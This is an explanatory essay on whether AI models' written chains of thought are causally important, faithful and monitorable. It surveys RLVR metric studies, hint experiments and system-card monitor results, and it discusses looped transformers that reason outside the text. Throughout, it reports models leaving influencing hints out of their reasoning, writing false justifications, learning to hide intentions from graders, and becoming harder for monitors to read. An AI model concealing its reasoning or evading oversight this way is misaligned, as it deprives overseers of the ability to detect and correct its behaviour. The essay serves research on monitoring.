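*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, from April 2026, tests whether RLVR makes small models rely on their chains. The researchers cut each chain off after every token and made the model answer at once. They call the resulting measure causal importance of reasoning (CIR):

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

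Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the chain, and $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to its eventual answer after writing only the first $k$ tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer is 90% probable from the first token onwards, CIR is 0. If it stays at 10% until the last token and then jumps to 90%, CIR is about 0.53 with base-2 logarithms.

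If the jump comes halfway through, CIR is only about 0.27, even though the first half of the chain was essential. A low score can therefore mean that the model spent many tokens rechecking an answer it had already worked out. A score near zero is harder to explain by rechecking, because the answer must have been about as probable near the start as at the end.

The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the chain contains enough information to reach the answer. The researchers removed the answer from the chain and had GPT-4o-mini follow the remaining steps twice, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with some steps missing.

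The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems that a program can score, such as rotating a matrix or filling in a small sudoku. For each task, the researchers trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples, allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote its reasoning. In an extreme case, a small Llama model trained on a number puzzle eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

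As a check, the researchers also trained models to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than those trained to answer directly. On tasks where either measure ended high, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. This makes the low scores more convincing, because the chains that seemed unimportant could be left out of training without reducing accuracy.

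CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On the other tasks, SR fell 63% of the time. Results were much better on competition mathematics, where accuracy on the hardest level of MATH rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

RLVR can raise accuracy without making the answer depend on the written reasoning, but on problems that seem to require written steps, it can strengthen the model's reliance on them. The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters and most of the tasks were puzzles, so the declines may not carry over to a model like R1 working on contest problems.

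In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between easy and hard questions in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. On easy questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the probes could predict the answer long before another model could infer it from the written reasoning. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote.

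Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Yet backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the probes detected a large change in the model's expected answer. This suggests that such remarks usually reflect real uncertainty, even though Kang and colleagues found that most reflection leaves the stated answer unchanged.

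### Training models to use the chain

The April study also tried two remedies. The first was supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, on eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote step-by-step solutions as if teaching a student, and the researchers trained the model on the reasoning without the final answers. After reinforcement learning, the approximate scores were:

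| Traces used beforehand | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The traces also improved accuracy, which levelled off at about 30% without them but reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. As with Llama in the Countdown experiment, the model apparently needed examples of a workable method before the reward could strengthen it. This is another reason to doubt that supervised traces mainly hold a model back.

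The second remedy needs no worked solutions. The researchers added either the CIR or the SR score to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could get a high SR score by copying the question into its chain, but the improvement remained when the researchers used a stricter version that removed paraphrases of the question.

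These rewards could still have side effects. A model might raise its CIR by delaying a step it could have taken earlier, and an SR reward trains the model to write chains that satisfy a learned judge. Neither score establishes faithfulness, since a chain can contain every step needed for the answer and still omit a note that influenced the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes another approach, which changes the structure of training so that information from the prompt tends to reach the answer through the chain of thought instead of bypassing it.

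### Hints that models leave out

Faithfulness is harder to measure than causal importance because researchers usually don't know what drove an answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, use a narrower test from earlier work by Turpin and colleagues. They add a cue to the prompt, such as a suggestion that one option is correct. When the cue influences the answer, they check whether the chain of thought describes that influence.

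Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Chen, Benton and colleagues also studied the effect of training on outcomes, which *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises as a modest improvement in faithfulness that soon levelled off. Exame reports that when they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, adds that training models to exploit a misleading signal more often did not make them mention it more often. One would expect this when models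 are rewarded only for using the hint, whether or not they report it.

Faithfulness rates vary too much to support a single figure for reasoning models. *Lie to Me* tested open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. It also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

The lack of any mention of a hint can also be misleading. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Whether such an explanation counts as faithful depends on what the reader needs, because it may accurately show how the model reached its answer but still leave out where the idea came from.

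A model can also pick the hinted option by chance, in which case leaving the hint out of its written reasoning is not unfaithful. If it picks that option 30% of the time with the hint and 5% without it, about a sixth of its matching answers would probably have occurred anyway.

### A newer measurement

Monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought depends on that chain revealing what influenced the model's behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, consider this monitoring promising but imperfect and warn that it may be fragile. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

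OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports lower monitorability for Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of its tests, which resemble the hint experiments, researchers change something in the model's environment, such as adding a hint, and a second model, the monitor, reads the chain and judges whether the change affected the answer. The score combines the share of real effects that the monitor detects with the share of cases without an effect that it correctly leaves unflagged, so a monitor that flags everything scores poorly.

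Averaged over all the tests, Astra's chains scored lower than Sol's at most lengths. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains that left out the evidence, including more that were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length, but Astra's longer chains still scored lower in a test involving patients' opinions on health questions. In that test, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its chains gave what looked like independent reasons. However, Astra's final answers cited the information more often than Sol's did.

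OpenAI says Astra seems both less likely to write out its reasoning and less likely to need to. The reduced need is consistent with the experiments on easy questions, since a more capable model can solve more tasks without written steps. These comparisons cannot show which part of Astra's training or design caused the decline.

A readable chain may even mislead a monitor. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. The monitor missed 19% of the records containing violations when it did not see the full chain, and 51% when it did. OpenAI has not said how many records this involved or why the monitor did worse, so the result is hard to generalise. In other published tests, reading the chain helped monitors catch problems they had missed when reading only the actions.

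### When graders read the chain

If a reward model or a human judge sees the chain of thought during preference training, the training favours reasoning that looks good to that judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* warns that reward models give high scores to plausible but unfaithful explanations because they have no access to what caused an answer. For 17 × 24, such a judge might well prefer a neat calculation to an admission that the model copied the note, and training would then teach the model to hide the copying.

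A reward on the answer avoids this pressure, and so did R1's helpfulness reward, which covered only the final summary. R1's safety reward also covered the reasoning. Such a reward can penalise harmful text in the reasoning, but it could also teach a model to leave out signs of a harmful intention without changing the intention.

In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommended that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). An SR reward like the one in the April study would go against this advice, even though it is meant to make the reasoning clearer.

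Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that OpenAI accidentally let graders see chains of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. The review examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not damage monitorability and mostly agrees with the company's analysis.

Even if graders don't see the chain of thought, their rewards may still affect it. The same parameters produce the chain of thought and the final answer, so a behavior learned from rewards on the answer could spread to the reasoning.

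### Reasoning outside the text

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in early September 2026 that a technique in OpenAI's Astra model improved its performance but made it reveal less of its thinking. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, and says OpenAI used it in part of the model's architecture.

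A looped transformer passes its internal numbers through some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times, so it does eight rounds of calculation instead of four. The extra rounds produce no text to read.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He and other OpenAI researchers say they limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. If the company's figure is right, Astra is far from a model that reasons entirely without words. With a fixed number of loops, it can still do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before writing a token, so long problems require written steps. But looping lets it solve somewhat longer problems without them. Several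 of the experts Kahn quotes worry less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

Pachocki also said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), which he co-authored, found both architectural and other causes. Better text prediction in the base model and some changes in architecture can each make a model better at reasoning without a written chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make a model better at controlling what its chain contains.

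OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. Fewer problems are hard for more intelligent models, which weakens the argument that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning. The argument still has some support. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and according to the system card, Astra does not seem able to hide its reasoning when a task requires it to be written.
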